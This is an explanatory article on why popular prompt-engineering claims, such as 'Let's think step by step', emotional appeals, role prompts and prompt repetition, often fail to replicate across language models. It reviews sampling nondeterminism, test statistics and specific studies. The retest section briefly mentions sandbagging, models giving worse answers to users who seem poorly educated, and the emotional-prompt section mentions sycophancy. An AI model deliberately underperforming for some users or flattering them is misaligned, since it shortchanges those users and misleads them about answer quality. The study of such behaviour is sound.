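# Why popular prompt-engineering findings often fail to replicate across language models

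## What is a folk prompting claim, and what would it mean for one to replicate?

A prompt is the text a person gives to a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and prompt engineering is the practice of writing and revising prompts to get better output. Much of this practice is ordinary clear writing, such as stating the task, supplying the documents, and showing an example of a good answer. A folk prompting claim is a widely repeated belief that adding a short phrase with no information about the task improves the answers. Examples include saying please, offering the model a tip, telling it that your career depends on the answer, and telling it that it is a world-class physicist.

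In a prompt, information about the task can look like lore. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the current guide to the company's Claude models, advises replacing the bare order "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and cannot pronounce ellipses. That explanation adds a fact about the task, which "This is very important to my career" does not. The career sentence may still change the answers, but only a test can show whether it does. Some folk claims began with such tests in published papers, but when other researchers try the same additions on newer models and different questions, the improvement often shrinks to nothing.

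### From prompt to answer

The text that reaches a model usually consists of the user's message and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the developer or operator places before that message, such as "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python." Two people who type the same question into different products are therefore not sending the same text.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software then makes what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice, appends the chosen token to the text, and repeats the cycle until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the top-scoring token. In the formula that Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024),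 in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give, a token with score y_i has the probability

p_i = e^(y_i/T) / (e^(y_1/T) + … + e^(y_N/T))

where T is the temperature and N the number of tokens. Suppose that only two tokens are in play, with scores of 2 and 1. At T = 1 the first has a probability of 73%. Lower T to 0.5 and it rises to 88%; raise T to 2 and it falls to 62%. As T approaches zero the probability approaches 100%, and "temperature 0" by convention means that the software skips the draw and takes the top token every time.

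A run is one answer sampled for one question under one prompt. At ordinary sampling temperatures, the same prompt gives different answers on different runs. Each token depends on the text before it, so one unusual token near the beginning can change the rest of the answer.

Even at temperature 0, the same prompt can produce different outputs. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can slightly change the sum. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects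 that order. How busy the server is can therefore change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When the team changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Differences this small can still change test scores. Atil and colleagues ran five models ten times each on eight tasks, at temperature 0 and with nothing changed between runs, and on some tasks the best and worst runs differed by 5 to 15 percentage points. The models were from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o generation, and the researchers' procedure for reading answers was partly hard-coded, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Some tasks are also more stable. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports three runs of GPT-5 on the same job, all with a success rate close to 96%. But on an unstable test, a four-point gain in a single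 run is very weak evidence that a phrase helps.

Experimenters also have less control than they once did. GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature. Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a company that resells access to models. The remaining remedy is to ask each question many times.

### Where the claims came from

The most famous prompting phrase, "Let's think step by step", comes from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022). Adding it after each question raised the accuracy of OpenAI's model text-davinci-002 on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%. That is a rise of 61 percentage points (78.7 minus 17.7), or a relative rise of 345%. Both figures are correct, but the same gain in points produces a larger relative figure when the starting score is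 low, which matters when a headline quotes a relative figure.

The next claim came from an automated search. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) had a language model propose instructions, scored each on arithmetic problems, and repeatedly fed the scores back to get better instructions. The best was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." It scored 80.2% on the GSM8K test set, against 71.8% for "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% for no phrase at all. The mention of breathing may not be what helped, because the same search with a different model proposing the instructions found "Break this down.", which scored 79.9%. All of these scores also come from a single model, Google's PaLM 2-L.

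Other claims spread through social media posts and paid courses, often with no test attached. *Context Engineering* (2026) describes a "romantic mythology" around prompting that "sells courses". The companies that sell the models have also endorsed some of these claims. An earlier guide from Anthropic promised "Enhanced accuracy" from giving Claude a role. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) quotes similar advice from Google, which tells users to "assign a role", and from OpenAI, whose materials suggest "You are a world-class Python developer." Anthropic's current guide claims only that a role "focuses Claude's behavior and tone", with no mention of accuracy.

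### How researchers test a claim

A test needs a set of questions with known answers, called items, and two prompts. The altered prompt is the same as the baseline except for the addition. The experimenter runs every item under both prompts, scores the answers and subtracts one prompt's score from the other's.

*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, gives a clear example. The baseline prompt opened with "What is the correct answer to this question", followed by a science question with four options and an instruction on how to format the answer. A polite prompt opened instead with "Please answer the following question", and a commanding one with "I order you to answer the following question". The researchers asked each of 198 questions 100 times under each prompt, for 19,800 runs per prompt per model.

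Those 198 questions are GPQA Diamond, one of two test sets that recur throughout this literature. It is the hardest part of a larger set of 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it includes only questions that two independent experts both answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. On the full set, the non-experts scored 34% after spending more than half an hour per question with free use of the web, compared with 25% for random guessing. Each question in GPQA Diamond is worth about half a percentage point of the score.

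The other set is MMLU-Pro (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, from law to engineering. Most (83%) have ten answer options, and the average is 9.47, so guessing succeeds only about one time in ten. Wang, Ma and colleagues also tried 24 styles of prompt and found that scores moved by about 2 points, compared with 4 to 5 on the older MMLU test. A large average effect of wording is therefore hard to find on MMLU-Pro. Retests often use only part of the set. Basil and colleagues, for example, took 300 questions from three subjects and ran each 25 times per prompt, at a temperature of 1.0.

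The way answers are scored can determine the result of a prompting experiment. Models respond in prose, so experimenters need a procedure, called answer extraction, to find the final answer. Kojima and colleagues prompted the model a second time to state its answer, and they tried two wordings for that second prompt. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the baseline scored 12.7% with one wording and 54.3% with the other. Adding "Let's think step by step" changed those scores to 54.8% and 52.3%, a gain of 42 points with the first wording and a loss of 2 with the second. Guessing by coin toss would score about 50%, so the 12.7% suggests that the procedure was failing to find answers rather than that the model was getting them wrong.

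An experimenter who runs each item many times must also choose what counts as a pass. With Meincke and colleagues' baseline prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed about 47% of the items if a pass required at least 51 correct runs out of 100, and about 30% if it required all 100.

### An average of zero

The average effect of an addition is the difference in mean score between the altered prompt and the baseline over all items. The item-level effect is the difference on one particular item. An invented example shows how far the two can come apart. Take 20 items, run each ten times under each prompt, and suppose the results look like this:

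| | Correct runs per item, baseline | Correct runs per item, with the phrase | Item-level effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1 to 10 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | +30 points |
| Items 11 to 20 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | −30 points |
| All 20 items | 100 of 200 runs | 100 of 200 runs | average effect: 0 |

The phrase changes the score on every item, but its average effect is zero. A researcher who happened to test only items 1 to 10 would correctly calculate a gain of 30 points, while one who tested only items 11 to 20 would correctly calculate a loss and advise against using the phrase.

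Something like this happens with real models. Over all 198 questions, GPT-4o scored about the same whether the prompt began with "Please" or "I order you". But on one question the two openings differed by 61 points, and on another by 63 points in the opposite direction. (These are the extremes, so they overstate the typical difference.) Meincke and colleagues could not explain why particular questions went one way or the other. This limits the effect's usefulness, because someone with a new question can't tell which opening will work better.

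### Four things "it works" can mean

Someone who reports that a phrase works may mean only that the score was higher on the runs already done. If they sampled once per item, luck may account for the difference. Kojima and colleagues took the top token throughout and treated their results as deterministic, which later measurements have shown to be unsafe. This hardly matters for their main finding, a gain of 61 points, because identical runs usually vary by far less. It matters much more for the 3.4 points their phrase gained on SingleEq, an easier arithmetic set.

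A stronger claim is that the phrase would also help on other questions. The 2022 results were already mixed on this point. The phrase greatly raised the score on MultiArith, but lowered it from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, and from 72.2% to 69.6% on AddSub, another set of easy sums.

A claim can also be tested by changing the wording. When one phrase works, either the idea behind it or the exact string of words could be responsible. If it is the idea, other wordings should work too. Kojima and colleagues checked this on MultiArith, where the baseline was 17.7%. "Let's think about this logically" scored 74.5%, "Let's think" 57.5%, and "The answer is after the proof" 45.7%. As a control, they also tried irrelevant text, and "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%. The idea of reasoning first therefore helped that model under every wording they tried, though the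 size of the gain varied by more than 30 points. Few folk claims have been checked as carefully.

The last kind of replication tests the claim on other models. The same phrase raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on MultiArith from 25.5% to 66.1%, but much smaller models gained nothing. Anthropic now tells customers that where its guide names a specific model, they should treat the technique as measured on that model and retest it before using it on another.

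A phrase can pass any one of these tests and fail the rest, but a folk claim implies that it passes all four. "Models answer better if you offer a tip" isn't limited to a particular model, set of questions or exact wording, so it covers all of them, while the evidence behind such a claim may be one sentence tested on one model.

### Reproduction and replication

*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) uses Peng's (2011) distinction between reproduction and replication. Reproduction means analysing the original data again to see whether the reported result follows from it, while replication means collecting new data. A reproduction can catch a faulty average or a broken extraction procedure, but it cannot show that a phrase helps on any question outside the original set, because it collects no new responses from the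 model.

Replications differ in how much they change. Vaugrante and colleagues retested several published techniques, including step-by-step prompting, with new models, a different selection of questions and in places slightly different wording. They reasoned that a failure under those conditions would prove the original claims "either wrong or not generalizable". The 2022 measurement of step-by-step prompting could have been a mistake, or it could have been accurate for text-davinci-002 but of no use for a model that already works through problems unasked. A retest that changes the model, the questions and the wording together can refute the folk claim, which was supposed to hold across all of them, but it cannot show which change made the effect disappear. To find that out, someone has to change one thing at a time, starting with new runs on the original model, which nobody outside the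 company can do once it has withdrawn that model.

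## What happened when several published techniques were retested together?

In June 2024 Vaugrante and colleagues tested five published prompting techniques on one shared set of questions. The original papers had used different questions and scoring, which made their results hard to compare. Many test questions were also faulty. In CommonsenseQA, punctuation errors alone affected 10.9% of questions. The team therefore picked 150 sound questions by hand from each of five test sets, 750 in all. The sets were CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA, NumGLUE (arithmetic), ScienceQA and a collection of Cognitive Reflection Tests, which are trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. Six models answered every question at temperature 0: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, and Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

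The additions included "Let's think step by step", a description of an expert for the model to play, and an emotional sentence such as "This is very important to my career". Another, called re-reading, repeated the whole question after the words "Read the question again". The team also tried adding a short biography that described the user as either an acclaimed molecular biologist or a man who had left school after third grade. This tested an earlier finding that models give worse answers to people who seem unable to check the answers, a behaviour known as sandbagging.

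Re-reading aside, these were the results over all six models and 750 questions:

| Addition | Average effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 0 points | 0.80 |
| Description of an expert | +1 point | 0.21 |
| Emotional sentence | +1 point | 0.74 |
| Biography of a highly educated user | −1 point | 0.20 |
| Biography of a poorly educated user | −1 point | 0.27 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the addition did nothing. Researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05, and none of these qualifies. (The p-value for the emotional sentences fits a gain of about 0.3 points better than the reported 1.)

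Re-reading did better, but only on Llama 3. The team compared prompts using the chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts of right and wrong answers depart from what chance would produce. For two prompts, a value above 3.84 is statistically significant. Re-reading scored 13.1 on the smaller Llama 3 model and 19.4 on the larger one. Chance would produce values this high less than once in 3,000 tests. With 750 questions, they imply gains of roughly 7 to 10 percentage points. No other model gained more than 2 points.

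The journal version, *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2025), added two older open models, Vicuna and BLOOM. It also added a sixth technique, Rephrase-and-Respond, in which the model restates the question before answering it. It again found that almost no technique made a significant difference.

### How small an effect could the retest have found?

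A result that is not significant may mean that the addition does nothing, or that the test was too small to notice what it does. To tell which, one needs the standard error, the typical size of the difference that luck alone produces between two prompts. If a model gets a share p of the questions right, and answers n questions under each prompt, the standard error is

SE = √(2p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 150, that is 4.6 points. A difference must be about twice as large (1.96 times) to be significant. Luck can also hide part of a real effect, so for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, the effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error. At 80% accuracy the retest's limits were roughly these:

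| Comparison | Answers per prompt | Smallest significant difference | Real effect with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one test set | 150 | 9 points | 13 points |
| One model, all five sets | 750 | 4 points | 6 points |
| All six models, all five sets | 4,500 | 1.7 points | 2.4 points |

In the published results, "Let's think step by step" raised the larger Llama's score on CommonsenseQA by 8.7 points, which was not statistically significant, and lowered its score on StrategyQA by 11.3 points, which was significant. That loss may well be luck too, because six models and five test sets make 30 comparisons for this phrase alone, and at a cutoff of 0.05 one or two of them should look significant by chance.

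The retest is strong evidence against large effects. Vaugrante and colleagues calculated that Kojima and colleagues had reported an average improvement of 36% from the step-by-step phrase across their models and test sets. The retest would have detected an effect close to that size, but it found an overall change of 0 points, give or take 1.7. For the expert descriptions, the change was +1 point, give or take 1.7, so a real gain of 2 points remains possible.

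The retest is much weaker evidence about small effects on a single model. The original re-reading paper reported an average gain of 2.7 points on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. If GPT-3.5 gains that much, a test with 750 questions will find a significant difference only about one time in four. Vaugrante and colleagues treated the GPT-3.5 result as a failure to replicate, but they would probably have got that result whether or not the effect was real.

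McNemar's test would have helped, because each model answered the same questions under both prompts. The ordinary chi-squared test treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different questions, while McNemar's test counts only the questions that the model got right under one prompt and wrong under the other. Suppose that re-reading changes the outcome on 60 of the 750 questions, 39 for the better and 21 for the worse. The net gain of 2.4 percentage points would be significant under McNemar's test but not under the chi-squared test.

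### What the baseline already allowed

The baseline prompt in the retest told the model to "Solve the task below" and to write its final answer after four hash signs, with no limit on how much it could reason first. GPT-4o's answers averaged 531 characters under this baseline. Adding the step-by-step phrase raised the average to 931 characters and changed accuracy by 0.01%.

The retest therefore compared reasoning on request with whatever reasoning the model did anyway. That is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to type the phrase, but testing whether reasoning itself helps requires a baseline that forbids it. *Replay Before You Reply* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such scores for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. On the arithmetic word problems of GSM8K, the model scored 39.8% when told to answer directly. With an ordinary prompt that permitted reasoning,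 it reasoned without needing a special phrase and scored 95.6%, a gain of about 56 points. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the scores were 93.8% and 95.8%.

Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 often answered the retest's questions without showing any working, yet the phrase did not significantly help it either. For example, when asked to pick the fiddle-playing state that comes first alphabetically, it replied only "Alaska", although Alabama was also on the list. The choice of questions may partly explain why the phrase didn't help.

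### Chain-of-thought prompting since 2022

Chain-of-thought prompting means getting a model to write out its steps before it answers, using either a phrase or worked examples. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 100 papers on the technique and tested 14 models on 20 test sets. It found large gains on mathematics and logic and much smaller ones elsewhere. On MMLU, direct answers were almost as accurate as reasoned ones unless an equals sign appeared in the question or the response. The step-by-step phrase also did best on arithmetic in the 2024 retest, with an average gain of 2.8 points on the NumGLUE test set (p = 0.18).

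The second of Wharton's Prompting Science reports, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), tested the technique on models that reason by default and models that do not. According to the summary in Wharton's *Research and Insights*, chain-of-thought prompting modestly improved the average performance of models that do not reason by default, but it also made their answers more variable. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length without being asked, gained very little and took 20% to 80% longer. The variability matters to anyone who asks a question only once, because a prompt that raises the average score can still introduce errors on questions the model used to get right.

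Asking a model to think step by step now seems to make little difference to the code most models write. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) had six models write 195 Python functions, three times each, with and without the instruction "Think carefully and logically, explaining your answer step by step." They then ran tests on the code. Only Mistral-7B did better with the instruction, with an average of 74 functions passing instead of 68. The other five models, including GPT-4o and the much larger Mistral-Large, each had one to three fewer functions pass. With so few functions, even Mistral-7B's gain of 3.4 percentage points could be luck.

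Adding examples to the step-by-step instruction helped more than the instruction alone. When GPT-4o also received two worked solutions and two deliberately scrambled ones, it passed 90 functions, up from 83 at baseline. Unlike the instruction, the examples contain information about the task.

Rudyk and colleagues partly repeated an earlier study by Khojah and colleagues, using the same baseline prompt, 195 functions and temperature. With that prompt, GPT-4o passed 47.7% in the original study and 42.3% in the new one. This 5.4-point gap was larger than the effect of the step-by-step sentence on any of the six models. OpenAI may have updated the model between the studies, or the two teams may have handled the output differently.

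More elaborate techniques also become outdated. In *What Survives the Next Model?*, Salsabil, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared published software-engineering tools built around language models with a newer model given a single automatically written prompt. For between 37% and 63% of the papers, the newer model beat the published tool, which was only about a year old.

### Why repeating the prompt did better than re-reading

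One of the better-supported techniques is to send the entire prompt twice, which adds no information. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025), from Google, tested this on seven models: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek V3. Each model took ten tests with instructions not to reason, which made 70 comparisons. All seven models improved, with significantly better results in 47 comparisons, significantly worse results in none, and no significant difference in the other 23.

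The researchers attribute the gains from repeating a prompt to how these models process text. When a model processes a token, the only other tokens it can use are the earlier ones. If the answer options come before the question, the model first processes them without knowing the question. In a second copy of the prompt, it processes the options again with the question already earlier in the prompt. Repetition should therefore help most when the options come first, and it did. The researchers also padded prompts with full stops to the length of a doubled prompt. This did not help, so extra length alone cannot explain the gains.

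The choice of tests favoured prompt repetition. Fourteen of the 70 comparisons used two tasks that the researchers had designed to show its benefits, such as finding the 25th name in a list of 50, where repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%. Another 21 put the answer options before the question, which is an unusual order. But even if repetition won all 35 of these, it also won at least 12 of the 35 ordinary comparisons and lost none. The researchers counted a result as a win at p < 0.1, which is a looser cutoff than usual, but chance alone would produce only about two wins and two losses in 35 comparisons at that cutoff.

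Re-reading is nearly the same technique as repetition, yet it did poorly on four of the six models in the 2024 retest. Part of the difference arose because Leviathan and colleagues used the more sensitive McNemar's test and the looser cutoff. Most of it probably arose because the models in the retest were free to reason. When Leviathan and colleagues asked their models to think step by step, repetition won only 5 of 28 comparisons and lost 1. Models often begin their reasoning by restating the question, which puts a second copy into the text anyway.

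In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-32B did better on five test sets when they repeated each question in the prompt. Repetition raised the average score by 3.1 points when they told the model to answer directly, but by only 0.7 points when it was free to reason. On GSM8K, the gain was 7.5 points with direct answers and 0.1 with reasoning.

In the other experiment, *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) used 25 questions from PISA, the international tests for 15-year-olds, in 43 languages. Doubling the prompt raised GPT-5.1's score from 78.9% to 84.2% with its reasoning turned off. Claude Haiku 4.5, also used as a non-reasoning model, fell from 87.5% to 86.6%, possibly because it was already writing enough to work through the problem. It wrote about 525 tokens per answer, while GPT-5.1 wrote about 11, barely more than the answer itself. Each score comes from 5,375 runs,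 but they all used the same 25 questions, so the size of the gain may differ on other questions.

Images provide a further test of this explanation, because a model that reasons in text can restate a question but cannot reproduce an image. Zhang and colleagues sent both the image and the question twice to 12 models, and every model's average score rose, by 0.1 to 1.7 points. The one model they tested both ways gained 1.3 points when it had to answer directly and 1.4 when it could reason, so reasoning did not replace the second copy of the image as it largely had with text.

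Some results still conflict. In *Asking Again and Again*, Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) gave five models reading-comprehension questions, repeated the question three or five times, and found no significant gain. Leviathan and colleagues later reported gains for two of those models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3. One difference is that Shaier and colleagues repeated only the question, not the passage. But they also tried putting the question both before and after the passage, so that the model could use the question while processing the passage, and that didn't help either. With 500 questions per test set, they could easily have missed gains of 2 or 3 points.

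No one has explained why re-reading helped Llama 3 in particular when all the models in the retest were free to reason. Shaier and colleagues also saw their largest gain on a Llama model, whose score rose from 24% to 30% on one test set when it had to answer without the passage. This may be a trait of the Llama family or a coincidence.

For text, repeating the prompt mainly helps people who have turned reasoning off to save time or money. On the PISA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 84.2% with a doubled prompt and no reasoning, compared with 93.7% with a single prompt and low reasoning, which used about 100 more output tokens per answer.

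## Do emotional appeals, tips and threats improve answers?

The claim that emotional sentences such as "This is very important to my career" improve a model's answers comes from *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The paper reported relative gains of 8% on one collection of tasks and 115% on another.

### Eleven phrases and a gain of 115%

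For their EmotionPrompt technique, Li and colleagues drew on theories of human motivation to write 11 short additions to place after an ordinary prompt. Some raised the stakes or cast doubt on the answer, such as "You'd better be sure." Others offered encouragement, such as "Embrace challenges as opportunities for growth." Two of the 11 told the model what to include in its response. One asked only for an answer and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The other, which did best on the harder tasks, combined an appeal about the user's career with requests for a confidence score and the main reasons for the answer.

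The team tested six models (Flan-T5-Large, Vicuna, Llama 2, BLOOM, ChatGPT and GPT-4) on 45 tasks. Twenty-four were from Instruction Induction and were mostly simple, such as making a word plural or adding two numbers. The other 21 were from BIG-Bench, a collection meant to be too hard for most models of the time. Vaugrante and colleagues later criticised the study for using only 45 tasks, but nearly every task had 100 test items, or roughly 4,000 questions for each model and phrase. A bigger problem with the headline figures is how the researchers averaged their results.

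On BIG-Bench, a score of 0 corresponds to random guessing and 100 to a human expert. These were the average scores over the six models, with the relative gains in brackets:

| Who wrote the original prompt | No addition | Average of the 11 phrases | Best phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10.16 | 10.61 (+4%) | 11.92 (+17%) |
| An automatic method called APE | 2.39 | 5.20 (+118%) | 7.47 (+213%) |

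The 115% matches the average of the two gains in the last column, 17% and 213%, so most of it comes from machine-written prompts that scored barely above guessing. Even with the best emotional phrase, those prompts scored lower than the human-written prompts did without one. Adding a phrase to a human-written prompt raised the score by at most 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. The 8% on Instruction Induction likewise matches the average of four best-phrase gains, each between 7% and 9%. Picking the best of 11 phrases after seeing the scores also inflates the gain, even if none of the phrases has any effect.

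Vaugrante and colleagues recalculated the gains using the average of all the phrases. They got 4.42% on BIG-Bench, or about half a point, and 2.58% over all the tests, or about one point. These figures match the results for human-written prompts alone. Averaging over the phrases but keeping the machine-written prompts would still give a gain of about 61% on BIG-Bench, but the 4.42% figure is the relevant one for people who write their own prompts.

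That small average gain did not hold for every model. On Instruction Induction without worked examples, the phrases raised Vicuna's score by an average of 5.7 points, Llama 2's by 2.5 and ChatGPT's by 1.7, but lowered GPT-4's by 1.8, Flan-T5's by 2.3 and BLOOM's by 3.7. A 2024 retest by Vaugrante and colleagues found no significant effect on any model. They left out "Are you sure?" because models tended to reply to that question instead of solving the task.

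### Did the phrases make answers more truthful?

Li and colleagues also reported gains of 19% in truthfulness and 12% in informativeness on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that often draw false answers. These figures match the average percentage-point gains across three models when the best phrase is chosen separately for each model and each measure. Choosing phrases this way can combine results that no single prompt achieved. With ChatGPT, for example, asking for a confidence score raised the share of informative answers from 53% to 94% but lowered the share of truthful ones from 75% to 61%.

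Averaged over all 11 phrases, truthfulness rose by about 3 points and informativeness fell by about 5. Both measures matter because a model can score 100% for truthfulness and 0% for informativeness by never committing to an answer. Vicuna's answers got those scores with one of the phrases.

The paper's other evidence came from 106 people, mostly students, who compared GPT-4's answers to 30 questions with and without an emotional addition. They rated the emotional versions 10.9% higher on average. But some of the published examples include a confidence score and a numbered list of reasons, because the combined phrase included instructions to give both. Participants may well have preferred those answers because they gave more reasons, in which case the improvement came from an ordinary instruction.

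*NegativePrompt* (2024) extended the idea to negative emotional phrases. It found that stacking several phrases from the same psychological theory generally did not help. On ChatGPT, these combinations beat the average single phrase on at most two of seven tasks.

### Larger tests on newer models

*Sticks and Stones*, by Joshi, Sharma and colleagues, is the largest recent test, with 28,000 trials on five leading models of 2026 using four sets of reasoning questions. The prompt was framed positively in 12,000 trials, negatively in 12,000 and neutrally in 4,000, and the emotional framings came in three strengths. The team set out four hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose the most favourable comparison afterwards.

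Positive prompts scored almost the same as negative ones, coming out 0.04 points ahead with a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to +0.42. A difference of more than about half a point is therefore unlikely. This result supports neither the theory that praise lowers accuracy by encouraging sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, nor the theory that threats lower it, as stress can in people.

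That result compares two kinds of emotional prompt, but the popular claim is that an emotional prompt beats a plain one. Here both kinds scored 1.3 to 1.4 points below neutral prompts. Each gap has a p-value of about 0.02 on its own and about 0.06 after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The corrected value is just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so the small loss could be due to chance. Still, these figures make it unlikely that emotional framing improves average scores on these tests.

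The models already scored 88.9% with neutral prompts, which left little room for improvement. A phrase that corrected one in ten of their mistakes would add only 1.1 points. On harder questions, a useful phrase would have more mistakes to correct.

Joshi and colleagues also tested a control with irrelevant, unemotional text. The results supported the idea that emotional phrases do slight harm simply by being a distraction, but this explanation is unconfirmed because the team added the control after seeing the main result. They also write in their summary that the original EmotionPrompt claim rested on 13 to 20 items, but Li and colleagues list 100 items for nearly every task.

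In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed one short sentence expressing the user's feelings before each question, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" The sentences expressed happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. Three models (Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2) answered questions from six test sets at temperature 0.

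Most of the changes were small. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, DeepSeek scored 95.0% without an emotional sentence and between 94.6% and 95.4% with one. A fourth model, GPT-OSS, lost 1.8 points when the sentence expressed anger, the largest change on GSM8K from a sentence placed before the question. Stronger wording, such as "I am extremely angry" instead of "I am angry", made little difference on medical questions. Sentences written by people gave similar results to those written by GPT-4o.

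The scores varied more on SocialIQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations, where emotional context could plausibly affect how a model interprets what people in a story want or feel. No emotion helped consistently, and the same emotion could raise one model's score and lower another's.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether a program could choose a suitable emotion for each question. They ran practice questions with each of the six emotions and recorded which versions produced correct answers. They used these records to train a small neural network, EmotionRL, to pick an emotion for a new question from its text. On five test sets, its choices matched or beat the average of the six fixed emotions, and the team reports modest gains over prompts with no emotion.

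This suggests that the effects on individual questions are partly predictable, and so could be useful. It does not show that emotion causes them. Different wordings also change answers to particular questions, so the same program might do as well choosing among six unemotional sentences. The method also needs many similar questions with known answers, which most people writing a prompt do not have.

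### When the question itself is emotional

Real users often mix their feelings into the question itself, which seems to do more harm than adding a sentence before it. In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) rewrote 900 mathematics and science problems in six emotional styles, using software trained to keep the numbers and relationships intact, and tested 18 models on the results.

In one original problem, Elvis drives west for 5 hours and then east for 8, at 18 miles per hour, and the question is how far he is from home. A small Qwen model correctly answered 54 miles. In the disgusted version, Elvis drives west for "a disgusting 5 hours" and then "slobber[s]" his way back at a "pathetic" speed. This time the model answered 234 miles, the total distance he drove.

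Emotional rewriting lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 points, depending on the model and test set. Neutral rewrites of similar length had no consistent effect. Disgust lowered accuracy the most, by 6.4 points on average, and joy the least, by 1.9. Archaic and bureaucratic styles did no harm, but gross details lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points even without emotional words. These comparisons suggest that vivid, irrelevant content interferes with the task. A system prompt telling the model to disregard such content helped two of eight models and made the loss worse for five.

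The evidence is weaker for the strongest models. GPT-5.4 scored 97.0% on the original GSM8K problems and 95.8% on the emotional versions. The score stayed at 95.8% when the researchers' software rewrote the emotional versions in neutral language. If emotion had caused the loss, removing it should have restored at least some of the score. Small changes of meaning during rewriting could explain the loss just as well. Dokme and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on GPT-5.4 is close to noise.

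Zhao and colleagues saw a similar contrast on GSM8K. Moving the emotional sentence to the middle or end of the prompt made little difference, but rewriting the problem lowered scores by 1.3 to 7.8 points, which they attribute to the rewording itself. Surprise was the most harmful emotion in their tests but one of the least harmful in Dokme and colleagues' tests, so the two teams' rewriting methods probably differed in more than tone.

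Emotional stories seem to have little influence when a model has clear rules to apply. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) asked eight models to make decisions in healthcare, finance and education. In one case, a mortgage applicant had a credit score of 672, below the required 680, so the correct decision was to refuse. One version of the prompt added a moving account of housing insecurity and danger. Another added an unrelated passage of similar length, such as one about a botanical garden.

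The stories changed almost nothing. Chun and Elkins measured the difference in approval rates with Cohen's h,

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates with the emotional and the neutral text. Their result was h = 0.003. If about half the applications succeed, this is a difference of 0.15 percentage points. They compare it with values of 0.3 to 0.8 from earlier studies of people, which would correspond to about 15 to 36 points, although those studies used different tasks.

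The models were still responding to the prompt. When the researchers changed a relevant fact, such as raising the credit score above 680, the decisions changed as they should in 82% of tests. Seven of the eight models also obeyed a direct order to approve the application regardless. A separate test with immigration cases found a small but detectable shift of 0.8 points. These tests do not cover decisions that call for judgement, where a story of hardship may be relevant evidence.

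### How tipping became a prompting technique

The popular advice to offer models money came from a test in December 2023 by a user of the social network X who had joked about tipping ChatGPT. The user asked for the code of a simple neural network, either on its own or followed by a promise of $20, a promise of $200 or a statement that there would be no tip. Compared with the plain request, the average answer was about 11% longer with the $200 promise, 6% longer with the $20 promise and 2% shorter with the statement that there would be no tip.

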